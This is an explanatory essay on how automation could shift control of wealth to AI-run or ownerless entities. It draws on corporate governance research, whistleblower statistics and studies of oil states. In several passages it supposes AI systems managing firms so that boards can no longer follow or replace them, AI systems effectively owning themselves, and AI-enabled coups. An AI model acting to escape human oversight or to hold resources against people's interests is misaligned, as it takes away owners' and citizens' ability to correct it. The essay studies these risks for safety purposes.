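# How automation could shift control of resources to entities without human-aligned goals

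## What it means for resources to leave human control

Companies, governments, pension funds and foundations hold a large part of the world's land, factories, patents and money. People draw on or influence those resources mainly through their ties to these organisations, such as owning shares, voting, working for wages, paying taxes, and buying or refusing to buy. A *line of accountability* is any such tie that lets a group of people reward, punish, redirect or stop an organisation.

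Several forms of human control over resources exist only because organisations need people. A strike works because the employer cannot operate without its workers, and a boycott works because the seller needs its customers' money. If AI systems and machines did most of the work, and in time much of the buying, these forms of control would weaken. Large amounts of wealth could then end up with organisations or AI systems that do not have human wellbeing among their goals, even without war or lawbreaking.

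The worry is recent in its present form. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world that grows richer while people gradually lose the ability to steer it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) imagines a network of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. Its title has become the usual name for people losing influence as they are replaced step by step, without a sudden seizure of power.

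### Title, direction and benefit

A self-employed courier with one van holds title to it, meaning the law recognises the courier as its owner, directs it by deciding where it goes, and benefits from it by getting the money it earns. These roles are often split between different people or institutions, mostly without harm. A trustee holds title to a child's inheritance and directs it while the child benefits. A pension fund holds title to shares, hired managers direct the investments, and retired teachers live on the proceeds.

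An imaginary delivery company has 100 drivers, ten dispatchers, a manager and a fleet of vans. Twelve people own its shares and elect a board of three, which hires the manager and can dismiss her. The company takes in $10 million a year and pays $6 million in wages and $3.5 million for vans, fuel, rent, interest and tax.

This company is a *legal person*, meaning the law lets it own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. So the vans belong to the company rather than to its twelve shareholders, who own shares that give them a claim on its money and a say in its decisions.

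The claim on the money is the *residual claim*, the right to what remains of an organisation's income and assets after it has paid everyone else. Here that is $500,000 in an ordinary year. If revenue drops by $300,000 and costs stay the same, the shareholders lose the whole $300,000, while the drivers and the landlord get what their contracts promise. Fama and Jensen (1983) define residual claimants as the people who bear the risk of a gap between uncertain income and promised payments.

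Control over decisions is harder to define, because no contract covers everything. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If new information makes a second print run profitable and the contract doesn't mention one, whoever owns the press decides. The right to decide whatever contracts and law leave undecided is called *residual control*, and it includes the right to replace the managers. In the delivery company, the manager decides what to do when a flood closes the road to the depot or a rival offers to buy half the fleet, but the board can overrule or dismiss her, and the shareholders can vote out the board.

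Residual control has limits and can pass to another party. A company that has pledged a machine as collateral may need the lender's permission to sell it, as Grossman and Hart note. If the company misses its payments, the lender can take the machine. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on Hart's work adds that whoever holds the right to decide also gets a better deal when the parties later bargain over the proceeds. People who lose control of a resource therefore tend to be less able to secure its benefits.

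Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control. By that definition, shareholders who have no power over a company are not its owners, even if they are listed in the share register. In legal usage they are still owners, and much of the disagreement about AI and wealth comes from the difference between these two usages.

### The delivery company automates

Suppose the company first buys routing software, and the ten dispatchers leave. A few years later, self-driving vans and loading robots replace the drivers. The wage bill shrinks to little more than the manager's salary. Part of the saving pays for the machines, part goes to customers as lower prices, and the shareholders keep the rest. Finally, an AI system takes over the manager's job of setting prices, negotiating leases, choosing insurers and ordering new vans. The company is now an *automated firm*, one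 in which AI systems and machines do the work and make the everyday decisions.

At this point, the same twelve people still hold the same shares. If the board can follow the accounts and can replace the AI system with another one or with a human manager, residual control has not changed hands. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes firms heading for a similar arrangement, in which people define the intent, machines execute, and a shrinking layer of people underwrites the results. The paper describes this arrangement as fragile because everything depends on that last layer.

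An automated firm is therefore not necessarily an *indifferent entity*, which is an organisation or AI system whose decisions give human interests no weight except as a means to its own goals. Indifference also differs from hostility. An indifferent delivery company would bring parcels to households punctually and politely as long as households paid well. If automated warehouses began to pay more for the same vans, it would drop the households, and its goals would give it no reason not to. A company with human managers might drop them too, but an owner who objected could stop it, and any extra profit would go to people.

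### Two routes out of human hands

One way resources can leave human control is through *nominal ownership*, in which people hold legal title to an organisation but can no longer direct it in practice. For example, a company's board might meet four times a year and read summaries prepared by the automated system that manages the company. Because rival firms close deals in seconds, the board agrees to fewer and fewer checks on the system. After some years, no one on the board can explain why the company leases land in three countries, and they can find out only by asking the system or hiring another like it. The shareholders still vote and may still collect dividends, but their votes no longer change what the company does. Christiano makes the same distinction between wealth on paper and effective control over resources.

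Owners had lost some control of their resources before AI. In publicly held corporations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Separation of Ownership and Control*, shareholders have little or no direct control over management decisions. The entry also describes what keeps managers in check, including takeovers, legal duties, incentive pay and the threat of business failure. *Agents Without Principals*, an article comparing nonprofits with ordinary firms, goes further and argues that shareholders in most of the business sector lost effective control to managers long ago. If so, ownership can be nominal to varying degrees, and rich economies have functioned with a good deal of nominal ownership. That is a fair point against alarm, but a limited one, because the control that shareholders lost went to other people. Human managers have salaries to lose and courts to fear, and they want most of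 the things their neighbours want. An AI system in the same role might have none of these traits, depending on how its makers built it.

It also matters whether the loss is reversible. Delegation is a normal part of ownership, and a shareholder who leaves the running of a company to others can take back the control she gave up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or a temporary handover does not qualify. By a comparable standard, the twelve shareholders have lost rather little if they could put a human manager back in charge within a year, at some cost, but nearly everything if the attempt would bankrupt the company.

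On the other route, ownership itself passes to an *ownerless entity*, a legal person that nobody owns. Suppose the twelve shareholders sell the company to a foundation. Its charter requires it to keep the delivery business running and growing, and its rules leave every decision to the managing system. The foundation owns the company and, through it, the vans, but has no owner itself. Nobody has a right to the yearly surplus, which is kept in the business and spent on more vans. Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing a purer case, in which some AI systems "effectively own themselves".

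Organisations without shareholders are common and mostly unremarkable. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2026) credit nonprofit enterprise with a large share of economic activity worldwide, in industries from artificial intelligence to beer brewing, and note that it often thrives without shareholder control. But *Agents Without Principals* points out that somebody still has to decide which objectives to pursue. In today's nonprofits, humans make that decision. The foundation in the example has neither owners nor human decision-makers.

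The case is different when an AI system runs a company but a human owns it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes roughly this kind of corporation for AI agents, called an "A-corp". The paper notes that if the AI system's private goal diverges from the owner's, the owner will not be inclined to let the company's assets serve that goal. It presents this as a limitation of the scheme, but the owner's reluctance also restricts what the AI system can do with those assets, and an ownerless entity would have no such restriction.

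| State of the delivery company | Who holds title to it | Who decides what contracts leave open | Who gets the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human manager and staff | Twelve shareholders | The manager, under a board that can dismiss her | The shareholders |
| Automated firm with a working board | Twelve shareholders | An AI system, under a board that can replace it | The shareholders |
| Nominal ownership | Twelve shareholders | An AI system | The shareholders, while the system keeps paying them |
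| Ownerless entity with no human decision-makers | A foundation | An AI system | The foundation, which reinvests it |

People could do well for a long time in the third row, and perhaps in the fourth, as customers. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people keep or increase their wealth, through capital, redistribution or a basic income, while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The first could turn into the second, because a dividend that shareholders cannot compel lasts only as long as the managing system keeps paying it.

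### Why scale matters

A single ownerless delivery company would pose little danger, because its customers could use another courier, the state could tax it, and a court could wind it up. Either route becomes a problem for humanity at large only if entities indifferent to people, whether nominally owned or ownerless, come to hold much of the economy. Customers would then have no other courier to use, and the state's budget would depend on these entities.

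*How to Count AIs* considers this possibility as an objection to its own proposal, and replies in part that the returns from automating human labour will have to go somewhere anyway. That seems right, so the question becomes who receives them, which ordinary statistics might not reveal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses "Hollow Economy" for an outcome in which measured activity grows explosively while humans lose control, which a government tracking only output would mistake for a boom.

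### Sudden takeovers and human power grabs

Christiano says AI catastrophe will probably not look like the better-known story, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence just because individuals and institutions follow their local incentives, even without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. In the delivery company, control shifts through contracts that people signed for sensible reasons, without anyone seizing it.

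*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled when software planned the routes but people still drove the vans, the transfer would stall too. The line between slow and sudden is also not very sharp. Christiano thinks a slow erosion of control could end in a rapid collapse, and he concedes that fast enough progress would move his expectations back towards the stereotype.

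Another related worry is that a small group or even one person might use advanced AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on the subject, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. This overlaps with gradual disempowerment, because even dictators today rely on other people to hold on to power, and AI could end that reliance. But the resources would still serve human goals. If one shareholder buys out the other eleven, commands the AI system alone and spends the profits on herself, the former drivers may be no better off than under an indifferent entity. However, societies have long-standing tools against people with too much power, such as antitrust law, taxes and constitutional limits. She will also eventually die and leave heirs, whereas a foundation can go on indefinitely.

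One situation can lead to the other. A sole owner who relies on an AI system for everything may come to own her company in name only, and she may then leave it to a foundation in her will.

### The questions that decide the matter

1. How much power do owners, workers, customers and lenders actually have over firms today?
2. What makes states, foundations and investment funds answer to people, given that many of them have no owners in the ordinary sense?
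3. When machines replace people, which of these lines of accountability break, which only weaken, and which survive?
4. Would competition favour firms that ignore human interests over equally automated firms that serve their owners?
5. How much faster than everyone else's would the wealth of indifferent entities have to grow, and for how long, before a tiny share became a large one?
6. Does the law let a company exist with no human behind it, or might it soon?
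7. How well do AI systems run businesses, and what do they do with money once they have it?
8. Which safeguards could keep resources answerable to people, and what would they cost?

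## How firms answer to people today

Suppose the delivery company, still run and staffed by people, expands across the country and lists its shares on a stock exchange. It now has 20,000 drivers and 50,000 shareholders, most of whom have never visited its depots. Investors value it at $2 billion, and the manager owns 10% of the shares.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a failing organisation into *exit*, or leaving it, and *voice*, or trying to change it. Shareholders can sell or vote, workers can quit or complain, and customers can switch to a competitor or ask for their money back. Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and are most likely to complain, may be the first to leave.

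### What the manager gains from other people's money

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means listed the largest shareholders of big American companies and found that top managers often held a trivial part of the stock. Ma and Shleifer's *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (2025) puts the usual holding at 1 or 2% at most, except for founders and their heirs. The delivery company's manager owns 10%, so she is more closely tied to her shareholders than most managers are.

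A manager's interests still differ from the shareholders', and Jensen and Meckling (1976) worked out by how much in *Theory of the Firm*. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on her own comfort loses a dollar. A manager who owns 10% of the equity loses only 10 cents, and the other shareholders lose the remaining 90.

Suppose a manager would value a $100,000 refit of her office as much as $30,000 in cash. She would not order it if she owned the whole firm, but with a 10% stake she would, because it would cost her only $10,000 and leave her $20,000 better off. The other owners would lose $90,000, for a net loss of $70,000.

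That waste is one part of what Jensen and Meckling call *agency cost*. The other two parts are what the owners spend on watching and restraining the manager, and what the manager spends on guaranteeing her own good behaviour. They think a bigger problem than perquisites is probably that a manager with a small stake has less reason to make the effort to find new and profitable things for the firm to do.

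When outside shareholders expect a founder to spend company money on herself, they pay less for their shares, so she bears the loss. Suppose her company is worth $10 million under careful management and she sells 90% of it. If buyers expect her to spend $1 million of its value on herself once she owns only a tenth, they will value the company at $9 million and pay $8.1 million. Her remaining tenth is worth $0.9 million, so she has $9 million in all. In general, if she keeps a fraction α of a company that buyers expect to be worth V′, her wealth is (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′. She gets the perquisites, but she would often do better to promise audits and limits on her own power before the sale, because buyers would then pay more. Jensen and Meckling use this to explain why firms would give investors accounts voluntarily.

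The argument depends on the firm needing money from outsiders. A company that can pay for its growth out of its own profits does not have to reassure them.

A manager's ownership stake also deters spending on perquisites much better than it deters theft. As Ma and Shleifer point out, a dollar spent on perquisites may give a manager only a few cents' worth of prestige, so even a modest stake discourages it. A dollar she steals is worth a full dollar to her, and with a 10% stake she is still 90 cents better off. Berle and Means were partly arguing about a different kind of misconduct from Jensen and Meckling. Berle and Means were concerned with theft, and they concluded that law was "the only enforceable safeguard" that an investor really had. Jensen and Meckling were concerned with perquisites, and they relied on incentives, lenders, boards and takeovers.

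### Shareholders

To vote well in board elections, shareholders have to know whether poor results come from bad management or bad luck. Few have a reason to find out. Someone with $5,000 in a company would gain $140 from a reform that raised its value by 2.8%, and one small vote almost never decides an election.

Shareholders delegate decisions to managers and a board. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen argue that organisations whose decision-makers don't bear the financial risk survive by dividing the four steps of a decision: some people propose it and carry it out, while others approve it and check the result. For example, a manager proposes buying 500 vans and buys them once the board approves. The board later checks whether the vans paid for themselves. This fails when the board knows only what the manager tells it, or when the directors owe their seats to the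 manager.

Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012), in *The Vote Is Cast*, used close votes to test whether shareholder votes change anything. Comparing companies with strong and weak shareholder rights can't settle this, because well-run companies may simply choose better rules. But a company where a proposal gets 50.1% of the vote is on average much like one where it gets 49.9%, and investors can't predict which way such a vote will go. If the share price then moves differently, the result of the vote is the likely cause.

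Cuñat and colleagues studied 3,984 shareholder proposals on corporate governance from 1997 to 2007, at companies in the S&P 1500 and 500 other widely held firms. On the day of the vote, a proposal that narrowly passed brought a return 1.3% higher than one that narrowly failed. They estimated that adopting one proposal raises a company's value by 2.8%, after allowing for the chance that the board would ignore the result and for later proposals that a win might encourage. In the following years, companies where a proposal passed also made fewer acquisitions and spent less on capital projects, which they took as a sign that managers were running the companies differently.

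That is good evidence that votes matter, but their power is limited. Most of the votes were only recommendations, and boards carried out 31.1% of the proposals that passed, against 3.2% of those that failed. Proposals on executive pay passed about 4% of the time. The price reaction was strongest for proposals to remove takeover defences, especially classified boards and poison pills. With a classified board, only some of the directors face election each year. A poison pill typically lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount if an unwanted bidder buys too many. Much of what shareholders gain by voting, then, comes from making it easier for somebody else to remove managers.

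When unhappy shareholders sell, the company loses no cash, because the buyers take their place, but its share price falls, which can attract a takeover. If a delivery company is worth $2 billion under its present manager and would be worth $2.5 billion under a better one, a bidder can offer $2.2 billion, replace the board and still make a profit. In the 1980s, according to Ma and Shleifer, 143 of the Fortune 500 lost their independence. The threat is weaker where companies have strong takeover defences or credit is scarce, and bidders may themselves care more about size than profit. Takeovers also put pressure on managers only when they fail shareholders, so a company that makes its shareholders rich by overworking its drivers is safe from them.

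Shareholders can also sue. Directors have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company and its owners. Courts are reluctant to second-guess honest business decisions, so these suits work best against self-dealing and false statements. The suits also tend to come after somebody else has uncovered the problem, because law firms file them almost automatically once the share price has fallen sharply.

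### Savers and the funds that vote for them

Many of the company's shareholders are institutions that invest other people's money. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, such as one of 500 large American companies, roughly in proportion to each company's size. The saver owns a piece of the fund, the fund owns the shares, and employees of the fund manager usually decide how to vote them. This puts another agent between the saver and the person running the company.

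An index fund can't sell a company it dislikes while that company stays in the index, so it can influence the company only by voting its shares or talking to its managers. It has little financial reason to do either. Suppose the fund manager charges savers 5 cents a year for every $100 and holds $100 million of the delivery company. If careful voting raised the value of those shares by 2.8%, the savers would gain $2.8 million, but the fund manager would collect only an extra $1,400 a year in fees, less than a week's pay for an analyst. Rival funds that track the same index would get the same gain without doing any work.

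A few large funds can decide a vote that 50,000 scattered shareholders would never organise themselves to win. Cuñat and colleagues found that share prices reacted more to governance votes at firms where institutions held more of the stock. So investing through a fund probably makes shareholder pressure on companies more effective but gives savers less influence over it. Savers who object can move their money to another fund, but few know how their fund votes, or would know if it handed its voting to an AI system.

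### Lenders

A bank that has lent the company money needs to know whether the company can repay and what its vans would sell for. The bank can refuse new credit, or seize the vans if the company misses a payment. Michael Jensen argued in 1986, as Ma and Shleifer recount, that this power makes debt useful to shareholders. A manager can postpone a dividend and spend the cash on unneeded growth, but she has to pay the interest when it is due.

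Debt also gives shareholders a reason to gamble with the firm's assets. Say a company has $100 million in assets and owes $100 million. It can take a bet with equal odds of leaving it with $150 million or $50 million. If it wins, the shareholders get $50 million. If it loses, the lenders are $50 million short, but the shareholders lose nothing because the assets were only enough to cover the debt. Lenders know this, so they write limits on new borrowing, asset sales and dividends into the loan. Jensen and Meckling add that a firm will often propose such limits itself to get a cheaper loan.

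Lenders have no influence over a company with plenty of cash and no debt. When they do lend, they care about repayment, so they consider a firm a good borrower if it pays on time, even if it treats people badly.

### Workers

If a manager at a delivery firm wants to bill a hospital for parcels that nobody delivered, a clerk has to write the invoices and a few drivers have to keep quiet. Each of them can refuse, quit or tell someone outside the firm. The manager can easily get around one refusal by giving the job to someone else, but this is harder when many people refuse together or when hardly anyone else could do the work.

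Workers also come across information that an outsider would have to search for. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) measured how much this matters. They began with 2,171 American securities lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against domestic firms with at least $750 million in assets. After removing dismissed cases, small settlements and other suits unlikely to involve fraud by management, they had 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. They then searched news archives, with about 800 articles per case, to find who first exposed each case.

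| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators outside finance | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Lenders | 0% |

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and various others account for the rest. The people with the most money at stake detected very few of the cases. Employees, journalists and industry regulators, who have no claim on the firm's profits, together exposed 43% of them. When cases are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, the journalists' share rises to 24%.

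These figures cover only detected frauds. They omit frauds that a board stopped early or deterred, so they can't show that directors and auditors are useless. They may also understate employees' role, since some could have secretly tipped off reporters.

Reporting often harms the person who does it. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Money seems to encourage reporting. Under an American law, people who expose fraud against the government receive between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. Such claims are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41% of the healthcare cases but 14% of the others. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in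 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, had any effect.

### Customers

Customers can hold a firm to account without knowing much about how it is run. A courier's customers know whether their parcels arrived and can compare its prices with those of other couriers. If they are dissatisfied, they can switch without calling a meeting or hiring a lawyer. Fama and Jensen start *Separation of Ownership and Control* from this pressure, arguing that the form of organisation that survives is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs.

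A courier firm's customers are a strong check on its prices and punctuality, but a weak one on problems they can't see, such as false accounts or exhausted drivers. Even when they can see a problem, they may prefer the cheaper delivery. The check also weakens when there is no other courier. People who live beside the depot and breathe its exhaust fumes may not be customers, and so have no business to withdraw.

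### Courts and regulators

All these other forms of pressure rely on the law. Shareholders need a court to make a stubborn board accept an election result, and a bank needs one to seize vans from a borrower who won't hand them over. The law also protects people who have no contract with the company, like the depot's neighbours.

Fining a company is an awkward punishment because most of the money comes from shareholders who did nothing wrong. Courts also cannot imprison a company, which Jensen and Meckling describe as a legal fiction, a name for a large set of contracts among people. So courts punish individuals as well. In 2005 a judge sentenced Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of WorldCom, to 25 years in prison. British courts can ban a person from running companies for up to 15 years, and American courts can bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies.

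But prosecutors have to know that something happened, and then prove who did it and in what state of mind. That can be very hard in a large firm, where one person approves a number, another enters it and a third signs the report. The 216 fraud cases in the study by Dyck and colleagues all ended without a verdict. Both sides had good reason to settle, because insurance for directors and officers stops paying if a court finds fraud. The defendants almost never admitted anything.

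Better rules may help expose fraud. In October 2002 a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. The timing is consistent with the reforms having helped, but auditors might have become more careful after Enron's recent collapse even without a new rule.

### Whether corporations are already misaligned machines

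Some writers conclude from this record that corporations are already indifferent entities. The novelist Charles Stross argued in a 2017 talk that corporations are "slow AIs", which Boing Boing (2017) summarized as machines built to pursue one kind of growth above all moral considerations. Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* compares companies' single-minded pursuit of money to Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields.

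Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, as are evolution and electoral politics. But this similarity doesn't remove the worry about AI. If corporations already do harm even though they are slow and have people in them, a fast optimiser without people could do more.

The comparison itself also has a problem. For Jensen and Meckling, a firm does not have a goal as a person does. Its behaviour, like the price of wheat, results from many people's conflicting aims, and they think it a mistake to talk about organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions". Much of the research on agency costs describes how firms fail to pursue profit relentlessly. Jensen and Meckling's list of what managers enjoy at shareholders' expense includes charitable giving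 and the respect and affection of employees. These are losses to investors, but they are also one way ordinary human feeling influences corporate decisions. An owner who eliminated all such losses would remove that influence too.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) instead uses the comparison to question the standard argument for catastrophe from AI, replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". In this version, corporations are likely to pursue goals, and it is hard to give them goals that match human values. Most other goals would be disastrous if pursued without limit. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, so they should gradually take control of the future. Yet most people think of corporations as a source of serious problems, not as a threat to human survival. Grace suggests that if the argument gives the wrong answer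 about corporations, it must be missing something.

She suggests some possible differences between corporations and AI. Corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to take over, and they consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. She argues that anyone who relies on these differences has to build them into the argument about AI.

The lines of accountability in firms contain two separate protections. The first is that people make the decisions. A manager who is willing to cut corners on maintenance may still refuse to do something that would kill her neighbours, and if she doesn't refuse, her dispatcher might. This protection is unreliable in any single case, as the treatment of whistleblowers shows, and firms full of decent people have done terrible things. But a large crime needs many people to go along with it, and any one of them can report it.

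The second protection is firms' dependence on workers and customers, which gives strikes and boycotts their force even against a board with no conscience. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's participation, without anyone steering them to do so. It lasts only as long as the dependence does. The record of corporations is therefore reassuring about AI systems only to the extent that firms using them keep both protections or find replacements.

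*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace picked the wrong test, because the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, and the worst risks should come from the most powerful organisations. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, is more hopeful. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that there are few cases of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis answers that people already control nation states, whose combined knowledge and skill far exceed any individual's. People do control states at least some of the time, but largely from the inside, as officials, soldiers, taxpayers and voters, so the example is little evidence about whether they could control an organisation that has no people in it.

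## How states, foundations and funds answer to people today

The delivery company pays tax to a state, which nobody owns. Some of the company's shares belong to a university endowment and a foreign government's savings fund, which have no private owners either. A bidder can't take over a badly run state, and a foundation has no shareholders to vote out its board. People keep such bodies in check in other ways. The most important check on states has probably been that rulers need things only other people can supply.

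### Why rulers bargain

A king who wants to fight a war needs money. Taking it by force is expensive, because merchants hide their silver or move it abroad and farmers bury their grain. He may collect more, with fewer soldiers, if he asks for consent and offers something in return, such as a say in how he spends the money. But taxpayers have little reason to agree if he can break his promise once he has the money, so they ask for an assembly that meets regularly and can refuse next year's taxes. Its members can then also threaten to refuse taxes in other disputes, for example over imprisonment without trial.

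In many accounts of early modern Europe, which Weigel (2020) summarizes in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, the cost of war outgrew rulers' older sources of income, such as land rents and the sale of offices. Rulers began to tax their subjects systematically, and the subjects resisted until they got concessions. Historians disagree about how much of this was a bargain, and some put more weight on coercion.

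Besides money, a ruler needs soldiers who will fire on his orders and officials who will assess taxes and run the courts. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when the army changed sides in December 1989, and he fled the capital the same day. Elections make this need for support routine, since politicians need votes to win office. But a defeated president leaves mainly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed.

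If the argument is right, a ruler who needs few people's cooperation to raise income should concede less. Oil provides a test, because a small workforce can pump a lot of it and the money often goes straight to the government. Political scientists call a state that relies on such income a *rentier state*.

### What oil does to governments

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared how democratic 113 states were between 1971 and 1997, on a scale from 0 to 10. Countries that relied more on oil exports had lower scores five years later, after allowing for income, religion, earlier scores and OECD membership. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Ross points out that farming employs many more people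 for the same value of exports, and that the proceeds mostly go into private hands.

Ross also tested the tax part of the argument. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, and when he added this tax share to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Lower taxes may therefore explain some of oil's effect, but most of it must have other causes. For instance, oil money can pay for patronage and police.

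The damage to democracy was also greater in poorer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a new field producing $10 billion of oil annually was associated with a fall of 0.93 points in the country's democracy score. At an average income of $8,000, the fall was 0.16 points. Large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

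Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a statistical model that compares countries can adjust only for the differences somebody has measured. One remedy is to compare each country with its own past. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* around that objection. They assembled data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their oil and mineral income rose. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on natural resources, only eight showed the pattern the theory predicts. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded there was no resource curse.

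Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, went back to the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also objected that the count of 53 countries had no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

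Andersen and Ross think the break came around 1980 because governments had taken control of oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced through better contracts. According to one estimate they cite, expropriations raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They say they can't prove this caused the break, because the records of nationalization aren't good enough. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A large rise in oil income lowered a country's score by about one point out of 100 over five years with the break set at 1980, but by 4.7 points with the break set at 1984.

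Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, mention Venezuela, where oil arguably paid for decades of democracy, and Indonesia and Mexico, which became democracies at the end of the last century despite producing a lot of oil. Ross (2013), in his review *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, argues more narrowly that petroleum makes existing authoritarian regimes more durable. This claim fits the evidence best, and it doesn't imply that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

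The evidence on foreign aid is thinner. Like oil, aid lets a government get money without taxing its citizens, and Ross cites a study of Jordan in which a drop in aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for political representation. But Israel has received a great deal of aid and has remained a democracy. Aid also differs from oil because donors can attach conditions and stop paying, which makes the government answer to them, though not to its own citizens.

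### Taxing people who have never paid

Two field experiments looked at the citizens' side of the bargain. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax. It randomly chose which neighbourhoods would get the campaign first, and Weigel followed 356 neighbourhoods. In the chosen ones, collectors went door to door, registered property owners and asked for the tax on the spot. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, which almost nobody did.

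The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods also made more demands on the government. Weigel measured this by whether they attended a town hall meeting with officials or delivered a written evaluation of the government to a box in the city centre. Either one cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. The campaign raised the share who did at least one by about 5 percentage points, an increase of 31%, and the difference was still there an average of eight months later.

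People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who hadn't. People on the register were more likely to take part, which suggests that residents were bargaining before they paid. One person at a meeting complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?", a question that only matters if the government wants the payment.

The experiment measured demands on the government, not whether the government met them. It also involved a very visible tax, and ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, notes that taxes hidden in the price of goods may provoke a weaker response. ICTD also notes that 75% of those who attended the meetings were men.

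Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran a related experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Indonesia that gets most of its revenue from the central government. Everyone earned a small sum for taking part. Half then had to hand over 4,000 rupiah, about 40 cents, as a simulated tax, and heard about the taxes in the district's budget. The others paid nothing and heard about transfers and oil money. Both groups went home with the same amount.

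In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% of the other group. The tax group was also more likely to withdraw support from the politicians in office. But when Paler gave everyone a postcard on which to praise or criticize the government, about 78% of each group walked to the mailbox and returned it. So the pretend tax made people more watchful but not more active. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse* entry, other researchers later re-ran her data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims. That confirms most of her calculations, but nobody has repeated the experiment.

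Giving people a say in budgets does not reliably make them more willing to pay tax. IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* describes how citizens in Sierra Leone joined discussions of the local budget by mobile phone. The government gained legitimacy, but only its supporters paid more tax.

Together, the experiments support one link in the dependence argument, that people who are asked for money tend to ask for something back. They provide less evidence about how rulers respond to those demands. The oil studies address that question, but their evidence is suggestive at best.

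### How far oil resembles automation

If machines did most of the work, much of an economy's income would arrive without most people's labour, as it does in oil states. This is the feature of oil that matters most to the theory. People in oil states can still live well. Saudi Arabia's government has spent oil money on programmes for its citizens, who have had little say over the services they receive.

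The comparison with oil states is too gloomy in one respect, because oil did most of its political damage in poor countries that were already dictatorships. If automation came first to rich democracies, it would reach countries more like Norway, which had been electing its parliament for generations before it found oil in 1969. Such a country can use its existing institutions to decide who gets the new income.

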